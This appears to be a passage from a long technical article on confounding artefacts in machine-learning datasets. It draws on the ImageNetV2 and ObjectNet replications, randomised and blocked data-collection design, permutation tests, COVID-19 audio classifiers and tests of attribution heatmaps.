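Every picture in the table has a measured selection frequency of 80%. Most of the original ones are clear pictures that scored slightly low by chance, while most of the new ones are unclear pictures that scored high by chance. The model's accuracy is therefore 20 points lower on the new pictures, even though its accuracy on clear pictures and its accuracy on unclear pictures are unchanged.

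More votes per picture reduce the problem but never remove it. Engstrom and colleagues work out a simple case in which the true selection frequencies follow beta distributions, with parameters α and β for the candidates. If n workers judge each picture, a share n / (n + α + β) of the matched set has the intended selection frequencies, and the rest resembles the unfiltered candidates. With α = β = 2, the intended share is 71% with ten workers and 91% with forty.

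The researchers can't detect the error from the original votes, because they used those votes to choose the pictures. Engstrom and colleagues therefore collected forty new votes per picture. On the new votes, the original ImageNet pictures averaged 85.2% and the ImageNetV2 pictures 80.7%. ImageNetV2 had been two points ahead and was now 4.5 points behind.

Both averages were higher than in 2019, probably because the new experiment admitted only workers with good records. To rule out this difference as the cause of the deficit, Engstrom and colleagues went back to the 2019 votes. They repeated the matching with five votes per picture and checked the chosen pictures against votes they had held back. The votes used for matching overestimated the selection frequency by two to three points. Using fewer votes also widened the accuracy gap, from 12 points with ten workers to 14 with five, as the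 explanation predicts.

They then estimated what the gap would have been with correct matching. The average drop across their models was 11.7 points. Reweighting the new pictures so that their remeasured selection frequencies matched those of the original pictures reduced it to 5.7. Frequencies estimated from forty votes are still noisy, so they tried two further corrections. The jackknife, which estimates the remaining error from how the result changes when one worker's votes are left out, reduced the gap to 4.6 points. Fitting smooth curves to the true selection frequencies reduced it to 3.6, give or take 1.5.

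The two corrections rest on different assumptions but roughly agree, so selection frequency probably explains more than half of the drop. The figure of 3.6 depends on the choice of curves. After that correction the slope was 1.01, with an uncertainty of 0.09, so the apparent advantage of newer models may also have come from the matching. There is still no sign that newer models lose more than older ones.

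Part of the remaining 3.6 points may also come from the procedure. One group of workers approved the original pictures before 2012, and another group judged them in 2018. The two groups may have understood the classes differently, and the new pictures only had to satisfy the second group. Engstrom and colleagues could not measure this effect because they did not know enough about how the first group judged.

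### Pictures with several right answers

*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) offers another explanation for the drop in accuracy: more of the new pictures show several objects. The study tested 315 models on the original and new sets. With one accepted label per picture, the models' accuracy was 6 to 14 points lower on ImageNetV2. When any valid label counted as correct, the drop was 0 to 11 points, and 78 models lost less than one point.

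This result needs some caution, because the lists of valid labels come from two separate projects. They give more than one valid label to 48% of the ImageNetV2 pictures, compared with 16% of the original ones. An earlier team that checked 1,000 pictures from each set found a much smaller difference, 34.4% against 30.0%. If the ImageNetV2 annotators accepted labels more readily, models had more correct answers available on the new pictures, and the gap would shrink for that reason alone. Having the same people relabel a shuffled mixture of both sets would show whether the annotators' standards differed.

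Some models in the 2024 test also lost less than the 2019 results predicted. The straight line from 2019 implies a drop of at least nine points even for a model with a perfect original score, so a drop of six is smaller than the line allows. Many of the newer models were trained on far more pictures than ImageNet contains, which may have made them better at recognising unclear photographs. Some of the ImageNetV2 pictures could also have been in that training data, since they had been on Flickr for years.

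ImageNetV2 was still in use in September 2026, when *IronViT* (2026) tested image encoders on ImageNet and four variants. Two encoders trained on captioned pictures, PE-Core and SigLIP2, had the highest average accuracy across the five test sets without any training on the ImageNet task. That average doesn't show how much accuracy either encoder loses on ImageNetV2.

### Photographing objects in random positions

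The second team, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), suspected that ImageNet is too predictable. People share pictures they like, so chairs on Flickr mostly stand upright in a tidy room, and a model can use the room to recognise the chair. For *ObjectNet*, the team had people take new photographs at home, with the background, viewpoint and rotation assigned at random.

A worker on Mechanical Turk received the names of ten household objects and picked one that was available, or asked for ten others. The instructions then specified one of four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom), one of three camera angles (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees) and one of 50 rotations. An animated box on the phone screen showed how to turn the object, and its outline stayed over the camera image while the worker lined up the shot. Workers could match the requested rotation to within about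 20 degrees. With a few exceptions, they saw no picture of the object, so that they wouldn't look for one that resembled the picture.

Barbu and colleagues kept 50,000 of the 95,824 photographs that the 5,982 workers took, in 313 classes. They rejected about 23% of the photographs because these showed an object on a screen instead of a real one. They rejected another 20% because these came from places where many workers shared the same rooms, which would have repeated the same backgrounds behind many objects. Other rejected photographs had the wrong background or showed someone's face. Barbu and colleagues released no training pictures, and their licence forbids training on the test set.

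Random assignment did not make everything independent of the class. Some objects are hard to balance upside down, so their actual rotations vary less than the assigned ones. Workers held certain objects more often than others, and some classes tend to have particular colours.

ObjectNet shares 113 classes with ImageNet. Six models from 2012 to 2018, all trained on ImageNet, scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet's photographs of these classes than on ImageNet's. ResNet-152, for example, identified 29% of the ObjectNet objects. These scores date from 2019 and do not show how well models trained since then on much larger collections would do.

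### Did the random positions cause the drop?

Barbu and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the randomised properties. For each class, they ranked the backgrounds by how well ResNet-152 did on them, then averaged the results over all classes. The best and worst backgrounds differed by about 15 points, as did the best and worst viewpoints. The difference for rotations was about 20 points.

But ranking noisy results has the same flaw as matching on noisy votes, since the "best" background in a class ranks first partly by chance. The shared classes have 164 photographs on average, or about 41 for each background. If a model had a 29% chance of being right whatever the background, the best and worst of four such groups would differ by about 15 points on average. For three viewpoints, chance alone would produce a gap of about 10 points. Accuracy varies between classes, which makes these figures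 somewhat too high, but the analysis gives little evidence that backgrounds matter. Ranking the backgrounds on half of the photographs and measuring the difference on the other half would remove the problem.

Barbu and colleagues also made a one-time exception to their ban on training and retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on photographs of the shared classes. Its accuracy rose from 29% to 39% with eight photographs per class, and to 50% with 64. On eleven other datasets, eight pictures per class had added about 37 points. They conclude that ObjectNet is hard because of its controls, and that a model can't easily adapt to it. The comparison is loose, though, because ResNet-152 had already been trained on the shared classes, so it had less to learn from the first few examples.

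The main critic of ObjectNet is the computer vision researcher Ali Borji, who blames part of the drop on framing. ImageNet pictures usually show a single object from close up, while many ObjectNet photographs include other things in the room. In *Contemplating real-world object classification*, Borji (2021) drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 photographs of the classes ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, and tested the models on only the area inside the box. Accuracy was 10 to 15 percentage points higher than in the published results. For bananas, one of the easiest classes after cropping, accuracy rose from 26.88% to 70.3%.

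With Borji's own code, cropping added 20 to 30 points, but his models had started lower on the whole photographs, possibly because he did not average over altered copies of each one. An earlier version of the work, *ObjectNet Dataset* (Borji, 2020), estimates that even a 30-point gain over the published scores would leave a gap of at least 15 points.

Cropping can't separate the effect of framing from the effect of background, because it removes most of the randomly chosen room along with the clutter. A model that had been misled by seeing a banana in a bathroom would also do better on the cropped pictures. The crop also locates the object for the model, which was not done for the ImageNet pictures in the comparison. A fairer test would crop both sets and also place the cropped objects on new backgrounds.

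Borji's other objection is to the labels. He found some that were wrong, and several groups of classes that are easy to confuse, such as envelopes and letters, or bath towels and bed sheets. Each photograph has only one accepted label, even when it shows several objects. Many of the photographs are hard for people too. Barbu and colleagues report that seven people reached about 95%, but they were asked to say which objects were present in a scene, which is not quite the models' task.

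The two teams also filtered their photographs differently. The ImageNet team kept pictures that most workers recognised. Barbu and colleagues told their checkers to reject only clear violations, so that the set would not favour objects that people find easy. ObjectNet therefore had no filter like selection frequency, and in the experiments of Recht and colleagues, changing the filter alone moved accuracy by 14 points. To find out how much of the 40 to 45 point drop comes from this difference, someone would have to collect selection frequencies for the ObjectNet photographs.

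### Old correlations in new photographs

A replicated test set can show that developers have tuned their models to one sample of pictures, but a team that copies a collection procedure may also copy its artefacts. For example, the ImageNetV2 pictures came from the same website as the original validation pictures, so they may well have the same link between compression and class.

Barbu and colleagues randomised rooms, viewpoints and rotations to break their links with object class. They may also have unintentionally weakened the link between camera and class, because each worker took about 16 photographs on average, often of different objects. A shortcut based on a property that nobody randomised, such as colour, could work as well in ObjectNet as in ImageNet.

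The lower scores on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet may only mean that the new photographs are harder, so they do not prove that the models used shortcuts. The same is true when X-ray networks score lower at new hospitals.

Comparisons within ObjectNet are better evidence than comparisons with ImageNet, because rooms were assigned to objects at random in ObjectNet, while the differences between the two datasets were not randomised. Researchers could use ImageNet to decide which room is typical for each object, then compare a model's accuracy across rooms in ObjectNet. Bedrooms might be darker than kitchens, but that should make both pillows and plates harder to recognise there. A model that relies on typical surroundings would do better on pillows in bedrooms and on plates in kitchens.

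## How to randomise data collection and check the result

ObjectNet randomised only three properties of each photograph. Anyone planning a new dataset also has to choose which properties to randomise before taking any pictures, because most artefacts are easier to prevent than to remove.

### Planning the collection

Suppose a team wants to train a classifier to recognise a leaf disease. It grows 2,000 plants, infects 1,000 of them at random, and has ten days and two phones to photograph them all. It could proceed as follows.

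1. List the nuisance variables. Here they include the day, the hour, the phone, the photographer, the weather and the state of the lamp.
2. Fix the ones that can stay the same. The team uses one kind of background sheet, one distance and manual camera settings, so none of these can reveal the class.
3. Block on the most important ones that have to vary. Each combination of day and phone is a block, which makes 20 blocks, and the team photographs 50 healthy and 50 diseased plants in each. Knowing the day or the phone then gives no help in guessing the class.
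4. Randomise the rest. A program gives every plant a random number and ranks the healthy and diseased plants separately. The 50 lowest in each class go into the first block, the next 50 into the second, and so on. A second set of random numbers decides the order within each block.
5. Blind people as far as possible. Numbered pots keep the photographer from looking up which plants are infected. They can't hide the spots, so a tripod and a fixed routine have to do the rest. Annotators should not see the day, the phone or a model's prediction. Whoever discards blurred pictures should work without knowing the class, because a stricter standard for one class would create a new artefact.
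6. Process all files identically, with one script and one set of settings, starting from files that the phones saved in the same format.
7. Record the order, time, phone, photographer and discarded pictures, along with the program's random seed. Without these records, nobody can later test whether a slow change in the lamp got into the data.

The two-step draw in the fourth point follows *Statistical methods for quantitative mass spectrometry proteomic experiments with labeling*, which describes it for tissue samples. *Randomized block designs*, a handbook page from NIST, the US standards agency, sums up the third and fourth points as "Block what you can, randomize what you cannot." In its example, twelve silicon wafers, three at each of four chemical doses, go through a furnace that behaves differently on every run. If the furnace holds only four wafers, each run should contain one wafer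 of each dose.

Some variables, such as the humidity in a greenhouse, can be measured but not controlled. The University of Texas at Austin's *Randomized Complete Block Designs* recommends adjusting for these statistically afterwards.

The same rules apply to experiments that run entirely on computers. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) warns against running all the tests of an old method in the morning and all the tests of a new one in the afternoon, because processors slow down when they heat up or when other programs are using them.

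Even when every picture is processed identically, information from the test set gets into training if a script rescales the pictures using the average brightness of the whole dataset. Lones (2021), in *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls*, advises calculating such values from the training data alone, then applying them unchanged to the test data.

### What chance guarantees

Every nuisance variable is equally common in both classes when averaged over all the orders the program could have drawn. This holds even for variables nobody thought of, which is the main advantage of randomising over balancing by hand. But the team uses only one order, and that one can be uneven by chance.

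Suppose that a lamp flickers during half of the photographs and nobody notices. With n plants in each class and a completely random order, the difference between the classes in the share of flickering pictures has a standard deviation of about

√(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/n + 1/n)).

That is 16 percentage points with 20 plants per class and 2.2 points with 1,000. A small study can therefore contain a useful clue by chance, and the clue will be in both the training and the test set.

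*Alzheimer blood biomarkers*, a guide to measuring blood samples, says that simple randomisation may not suit studies with fewer than 200 samples and recommends putting equal numbers from each group into every block. *Omixer*, which presents a program for arranging samples, explains that a single random draw can leave batch strongly correlated with the biology under study, particularly when there are many small batches.

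Before taking any photographs, the team can check its random draw by comparing the classes on every variable it has recorded. If the classes differ by more than a limit set in advance, the team draws again. Redrawing can balance only the recorded variables, so a larger sample is the only protection against chance differences in the others.

### How high a nuisance-only score has to be

After collecting the photographs, the team holds out all those from two days as a test set of 400, half of them of diseased plants. The corners of each photograph show only the sheet. The team trains a model on the corners of the other 1,600 photographs and tests it on the corners of the 400.

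If the corners contain no clue, each answer has a 50% chance of being correct. For n independent photographs, the number of correct answers has a standard deviation of √(n × 0.5 × 0.5). For 400 photographs, this is 10 correct answers, or 2.5 percentage points of accuracy. A score of 60% is four standard deviations above chance, and guessing would reach it less than once in 25,000 tests.

Even a much lower score should worry the team. Guessing gets 217 or more right (54.25%) in just under 5% of tests. But a model can also score below that when the corners do contain a clue. If they allowed it to be right 55% of the time, it would score under 54.25% in more than a third of such tests.

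Photographs taken on the same day share their light, so the 400 photographs may not be independent. The blocks keep that light from predicting disease. Half of the plants photographed each day were diseased, so a model that labels every picture from a dim day "diseased" gets exactly half of them right.

When the classes are unequal or the data have a complicated structure, a permutation test is safer than this formula. Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, describe a version for classifiers. One shuffles the labels, trains and tests the model again, and repeats this M times to see what scores arise when there is nothing to learn. The p-value, which measures how easily chance could produce the real score, is

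p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high) / (1 + M).

If none of 999 shuffles scores as high as the real labels, p is 0.001. The shuffling has to follow the experimental design, so the plant team should exchange labels only within a block. *Restricted Block Permutation for Two-Sample Testing* (2025) confirms that the test stays valid when only some shuffles are allowed.

A permutation test on whole photographs can't detect a shortcut. It shows only that the pictures are related to the labels, so a classifier that relied on the copyright tag in the horse pictures would pass easily. To find artefacts, researchers have to combine it with a nuisance-only test.

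### When a whole session belongs to one class

Changing plants between photographs takes time, so a team might instead photograph only one class in each session. Suppose it takes 100 photographs in each of four sessions and draws lots to choose which two sessions get the diseased plants. The unit of randomisation is then the session, so the team has randomised only four units.

Two sessions out of four can be chosen in 4! / (2! × 2!) = 6 ways. Say the team predicts that diseased leaves will look yellower, and the two diseased sessions do turn out yellowest. If the disease had no effect on colour, the draw would still have picked those two sessions one time in six. A one-sided permutation test therefore can't give a p-value below 1/6, or about 17%, even with 100,000 photographs per session. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that such a limit exists because the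 arrangement the researchers used is always one of those counted.

The smallest possible p-value is 1/3 when the test uses the accuracy of a retrained classifier. Swapping the names of the two classes doesn't change the accuracy, so the six arrangements form three pairs with equal scores.

| Sessions, half for each class | Possible allocations | Lowest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 16.7% |
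| 6 | 20 | 5.0% |
| 8 | 70 | 1.4% |
| 10 | 252 | 0.4% |

Shuffling the 400 labels individually would produce a very small p-value, but it would treat the photographs as if they had been randomised individually. The p-value would mostly reflect differences between sessions, which exist whatever the photographs show. If the team had mixed 50 plants of each class in every session, the same 400 photographs would have had about 10¹¹⁶ possible allocations.

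### When nobody can assign the label

The plant team could infect its plants at random, but doctors can't do that to patients. They can still randomise what happens after a patient joins the study. *Automated splitting into batches for observational biomedical studies with sequential processing* points out that collecting samples and processing them are often separate steps. A laboratory can therefore choose at random which day to analyse each blood sample. *RIPOSTE*, a framework for planning laboratory research, recommends putting a random selection of patients and healthy people into every batch, much as cell biologists can do with wells on a plate.

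The best remedy for differences that arise before processing is to take both classes from every source in similar proportions, so that recognising the hospital doesn't help predict the class. *Predicting Cognitive Tasks from Single-Channel EEG through Task-Semantic Alignment* (2026) proposes something similar for brain recordings. People would watch videos passively, to learn the material for a test, or to look out for a particular event. The mental task would then vary while the surroundings and equipment stayed the same.

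When every source has both classes, researchers can also use grouped splits, holding out each source in turn. If the data already exist, the remaining option is matching, which means keeping only a subset in which each class has the same number of people for every combination of certain recorded characteristics, such as age band and sex. A large British study shows how much matching can change a result.

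### Listening for COVID-19

During the pandemic, many teams tried to detect COVID-19 from the sound of coughs or voices. *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening* (Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues, 2022) counted 93 papers with encouraging results, 44 of which reported an AUC or F1 score above 0.90. It then analysed recordings from 67,842 people with laboratory test results, 23,514 of them positive. Each person recorded coughs, sharp breaths and a spoken sentence. The sentence gave the best results, so the AUCs below are for that recording unless stated otherwise.

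Participants joined by two routes. NHS Test and Trace mostly tested people who had symptoms or had met an infected person, and at first the study invited them only after a positive result. REACT-1 was a survey that tested a random sample of the population. In *Statistical Design and Analysis for Robust Machine Learning* (2022), Pigoli, Baker and colleagues give the counts for an early part of the data:

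| | Infected | Not infected |
|---|---|---|
| Joined through Test and Trace | 13,035 | 962 |
| Joined through REACT-1 | 164 | 22,857 |
| Reported a symptom | 12,753 | 5,548 |
| Reported no symptom | 446 | 18,271 |

The route alone would predict infection with an AUC of 0.97, and having any symptom would give 0.87, using the formula for a two-valued cue. A listener can hear a blocked nose in a recording, though not the route itself. Age could also help predict infection, since the median age of infected participants was 12 years lower than that of uninfected participants.

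On a random split, Coppock and colleagues' best network had an AUC of 0.846, in line with earlier papers. They then built a matched test set of 907 infected and 907 uninfected people, with equal numbers of each for every combination of route, ten-year age band, gender and six yes-or-no questions about symptoms and asthma. The AUC fell to 0.619. The two results also came from different training data, but that was not the main reason for the fall, because training on matched data gave an AUC of 0.635.

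Pigoli and colleagues compared a simpler audio classifier with one that received no sound at all, only recorded details about each participant:

| Test set | Sound only | Recorded details only |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Designed to be difficult | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Matched | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The difficult set contained languages and places absent from training, and people whose infection status would be wrongly predicted from their recruitment route, such as everyone infected in REACT-1.

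In the last row, the classifier without sound should have scored 0.50 if the matching had made the two groups alike in every recorded detail. It scored 0.59, probably because the matching left out details such as fever and loss of taste, and because ages still differed within the ten-year bands. The same differences could account for the 0.60 from sound.

Coppock and colleagues looked for further confounding by replacing the measurements of each infected person's recording with those of the most similar uninfected person, which should remove any sound specific to COVID-19. The simpler classifier's AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.55, still above the 0.50 expected by chance. This suggests that the classifier relied on other cues, perhaps the room where people made the recording, but the researchers call the evidence inconclusive.

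Participants weren't blinded to their test results either. According to *A large-scale and PCR-referenced vocal audio dataset for COVID-19* (2022), they learned their results at about the time the laboratory processed the test, and the analysis included only recordings made after that. Someone who knows that they are infected may cough harder, sound worried or be shut in a bedroom. Matching can't remove these differences, because one group knew they had tested positive and the other knew they had tested negative. Recording people when they took the swab would have avoided the problem.

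### What matching can wrongly remove

COVID-19 makes people cough and blocks their noses, and both change how they sound. When researchers match on these symptoms, they remove that part of the signal even though the disease caused it. The 0.619 therefore measures how much a voice reveals about COVID-19 beyond what people could report about themselves, not how well a voice can reveal the disease overall.

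Coppock and colleagues did this deliberately, because asking people whether they have a cough is simpler than analysing a recording. They also had reason to distrust the symptoms in their data, because infection and symptoms both made people more likely to join the study, which strengthened the correlation between the two. It was 0.66 among participants, but would be about 0.15 in a general population with 2% infected.

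To preserve the real link between symptoms and infection, they drew another test set to resemble the general population, in which 65% of infected and 20% of uninfected people had symptoms. On this set, the network scored 0.733 from sound, while a classifier based on a questionnaire about symptoms and personal details scored 0.757. Using both gave 0.787. The gain was small but statistically clear, so sound did add something to the questionnaire. Whether it would make screening more useful depended on how common infection was and how much harm came from isolating people needlessly. On another team's recordings of coughs, the gap was wider, with the questionnaire scoring 0.81 and sound 0.68.

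Matching can also change which people a result applies to. REACT-1 had only 164 infected participants, so at least 820 of the 984 pairs in Pigoli and colleagues' matched set must have come from Test and Trace. The matched result therefore mostly describes people who had a reason to seek a test.

Variables that affect the recording but aren't caused by the disease, such as age and microphone, are good candidates for matching. Matching on an effect of the disease narrows the question being studied, so researchers should state which question they are asking.

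### Finding out whether a model uses a clue

If the corner test finds a clue, the plant team can swap it between classes to see whether the model trained on whole pictures uses it. DeGrave and colleagues did this with the markers on chest X-rays.

In a bachelor's thesis, *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Hidayat (2026) trained networks on pictures in which each handwritten digit had its own set of background photographs, so the background alone gave away the digit. Hidayat then tested the networks on pictures with the same backgrounds reassigned among the digits. Because these backgrounds had appeared in training, a fall in accuracy could not be due to unfamiliar backgrounds.

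With eight backgrounds per digit, a small network named the right digit in 71.3% of the pictures with reassigned backgrounds. In 26.9%, it named the digit paired with the background in training. Combining eight such networks raised the first figure to 88.4% and lowered the second to 16.3%. The combined networks' figures add up to more than 100%, so some backgrounds must still have been paired with their original digit. Random reassignment leaves about one in ten pairings unchanged, so even a network that ignored the background would name the digit paired with it in training about 10% of the time.

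A control network trained on digits without backgrounds reached about 94% accuracy, so the digits themselves were easy enough to read. A larger network got only 13.0% of the reassigned pictures right, so one model's result may not apply to another trained on the same data.

The same method works for information that accompanies a picture. *Text Over Image* (2026) tests models that judge whether a medical image is synthetic and are also given a written record about it. The test replaces one entry in the record with "Unknown", repeats the question and checks whether the verdict changes. Replacing the entry instead of deleting it keeps the rest of the input the same. If a model's answers vary between runs, one would also need to repeat the question with the original record to see how often the verdict changes without any edit.

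Swaps can only test a clue that someone already suspects. Testing on a held-out collection doesn't require a suspected clue, but it can miss a problem if the collection contains the same clue. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) split images into coarse and fine patterns and searched for small sets of patterns that were enough for a network to recognise a class. For some ImageNet classes, about 5% of the patterns were enough. Networks that relied on them still did well on new test sets that kept the objects' textures, but failed on drawings and cartoons. Texture is a property of the object, so relying on it is a shortcut rather than an artefact of collection.

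### Planting an artefact

When a check finds nothing, the team needs to know whether the check could have detected a clue. To find out, the team could add one to a copy of the data. The plant team could slightly brighten the corners of all the diseased pictures, repeat the corner test, and weaken the change until the test no longer detects it. This would show roughly how strong a clue of that kind must be before the test can detect it.

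*Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) tested a remedy for shortcut learning by adding artificial clues to pictures of skin lesions and chest X-rays. The clues were small squares and faint noise, with the noise imitating differences between scanners. In the training images, the clues appeared more often with one diagnosis than the other, to a degree that the researchers varied. In the test images, they were equally common with both, so a model that had learned to use them would lose accuracy. A method that copes with planted squares may still fail on real artefacts that look very different.

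Planted clues can test the analyst as well as the model. *DrugTargetWorld* (Margolis, Schmiedmayer and colleagues, 2026) simulated 20 medical databases, each with genetic, protein and health data for 54,000 imaginary people. Some proteins caused heart disease, while others only appeared to because of biases built into the simulation. Nine AI agents, which write and run their own analyses, had to tell the two kinds apart. The two best agents found 64% of the true causes on average, but none of the nine could reliably recognise the misleading proteins. Newer agents may do better, but for now the result is a reason not to rely on clever analysis to separate cause from bias when the data confound them.

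### Why heatmaps are weak evidence

Attribution maps, such as the heatmaps of the horse pictures, are a popular way to look for shortcuts because they need no new data and no suspect. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether they show what a network has learned. They put a translucent watermark on photographs of cats and dogs and made three versions of the dataset. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark. In the balanced version, half of each did, and in the third version none did. The table gives the AUCs of networks trained and tested on each:

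| Trained on | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested on no watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Balanced | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| No watermarks | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The network in the first row used the watermark, since its AUC fell by 0.13 when the watermark no longer indicated the class. The network in the second row did not depend on it. If heatmaps revealed what a network relies on, they should differ clearly between these two networks.

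Clark and colleagues applied five attribution methods and measured how much importance each gave to the watermarked area compared with the picture as a whole. For every kind of network, the area received about twice the average importance when it contained the watermark and about the average when it did not. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in importance. Whether the network had trained on the confounded or the balanced version made little difference, explaining only 2% or 3%. The methods gave the watermark even more importance when the network had never seen one in training.

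The maps resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which uses no information from a network. Some also depended on how the files stored colour. When Clark and colleagues encoded bright pixels as low numbers instead of high ones, two of the methods gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it, although the networks classified the pictures just as well.

These percentages partly reflect the design of the experiment. In the confounded training set, the watermark was on 80% of one class's images and 20% of the other's, while in the balanced set it was on half of each. It might have shown up more clearly if it had predicted the class perfectly. A network trained on the balanced set may also have to detect the watermark in order to see the animal beneath it, so some importance there would be justified. All five methods did give the watermark slightly more importance after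 confounded training, but the difference is far too small for someone looking at a few maps to tell a shortcut from an eye-catching detail.

One of the methods was the kind Lapuschkin and colleagues had used on the horse pictures, with the same settings, so a bright copyright tag might have stood out in their heatmaps even if the classifier had ignored it. Their conclusion still holds because they confirmed it by editing the pictures. Heatmaps are best used for deciding what to edit next.

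### The costs of randomising

Randomised collection is slower because the plant team has to switch between healthy and diseased plants all day instead of carrying in one class at a time. The extra handling also makes it easier to mix up two pots, which would put wrong labels in the data. In ETH Zurich's example of a drug experiment, it is similarly tempting to give each of eleven drugs its own column on a plate because that keeps the work simple. Barcodes and a printed collection order reduce the risk of mistakes.

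Correcting imbalances after data collection can mean discarding most of the data. Pigoli and colleagues had 11,121 recordings in their difficult test set, and matching kept only 1,968. They recommend watching for imbalances while a study is still running and making an extra effort to recruit missing groups, which in their case were people with symptoms but no infection.

Randomisation can also change what is being measured. In the EEG experiments, mixing the classes may weaken the brain's response to each picture. In ObjectNet, randomisation produced photographs of objects in positions where people rarely see them. Fixing a variable instead can limit where a classifier works. A classifier trained on leaves photographed under one lamp can't use the lighting as a shortcut, but it may fail outdoors. Photographing both classes under each of several lamps takes more work but avoids both problems.

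Randomising breaks some links that are real and useful, such as the one between waterbirds and water. A randomised test set can show what a model has learned, but the model may score lower on it than it would in everyday use. Measuring everyday performance requires a second test set, collected under the conditions in which people will use the model. For brain recordings, *Predicting Cognitive Tasks from Single-Channel EEG through Task-Semantic Alignment* suggests starting with controlled sessions at a computer, then recording at home or at work.
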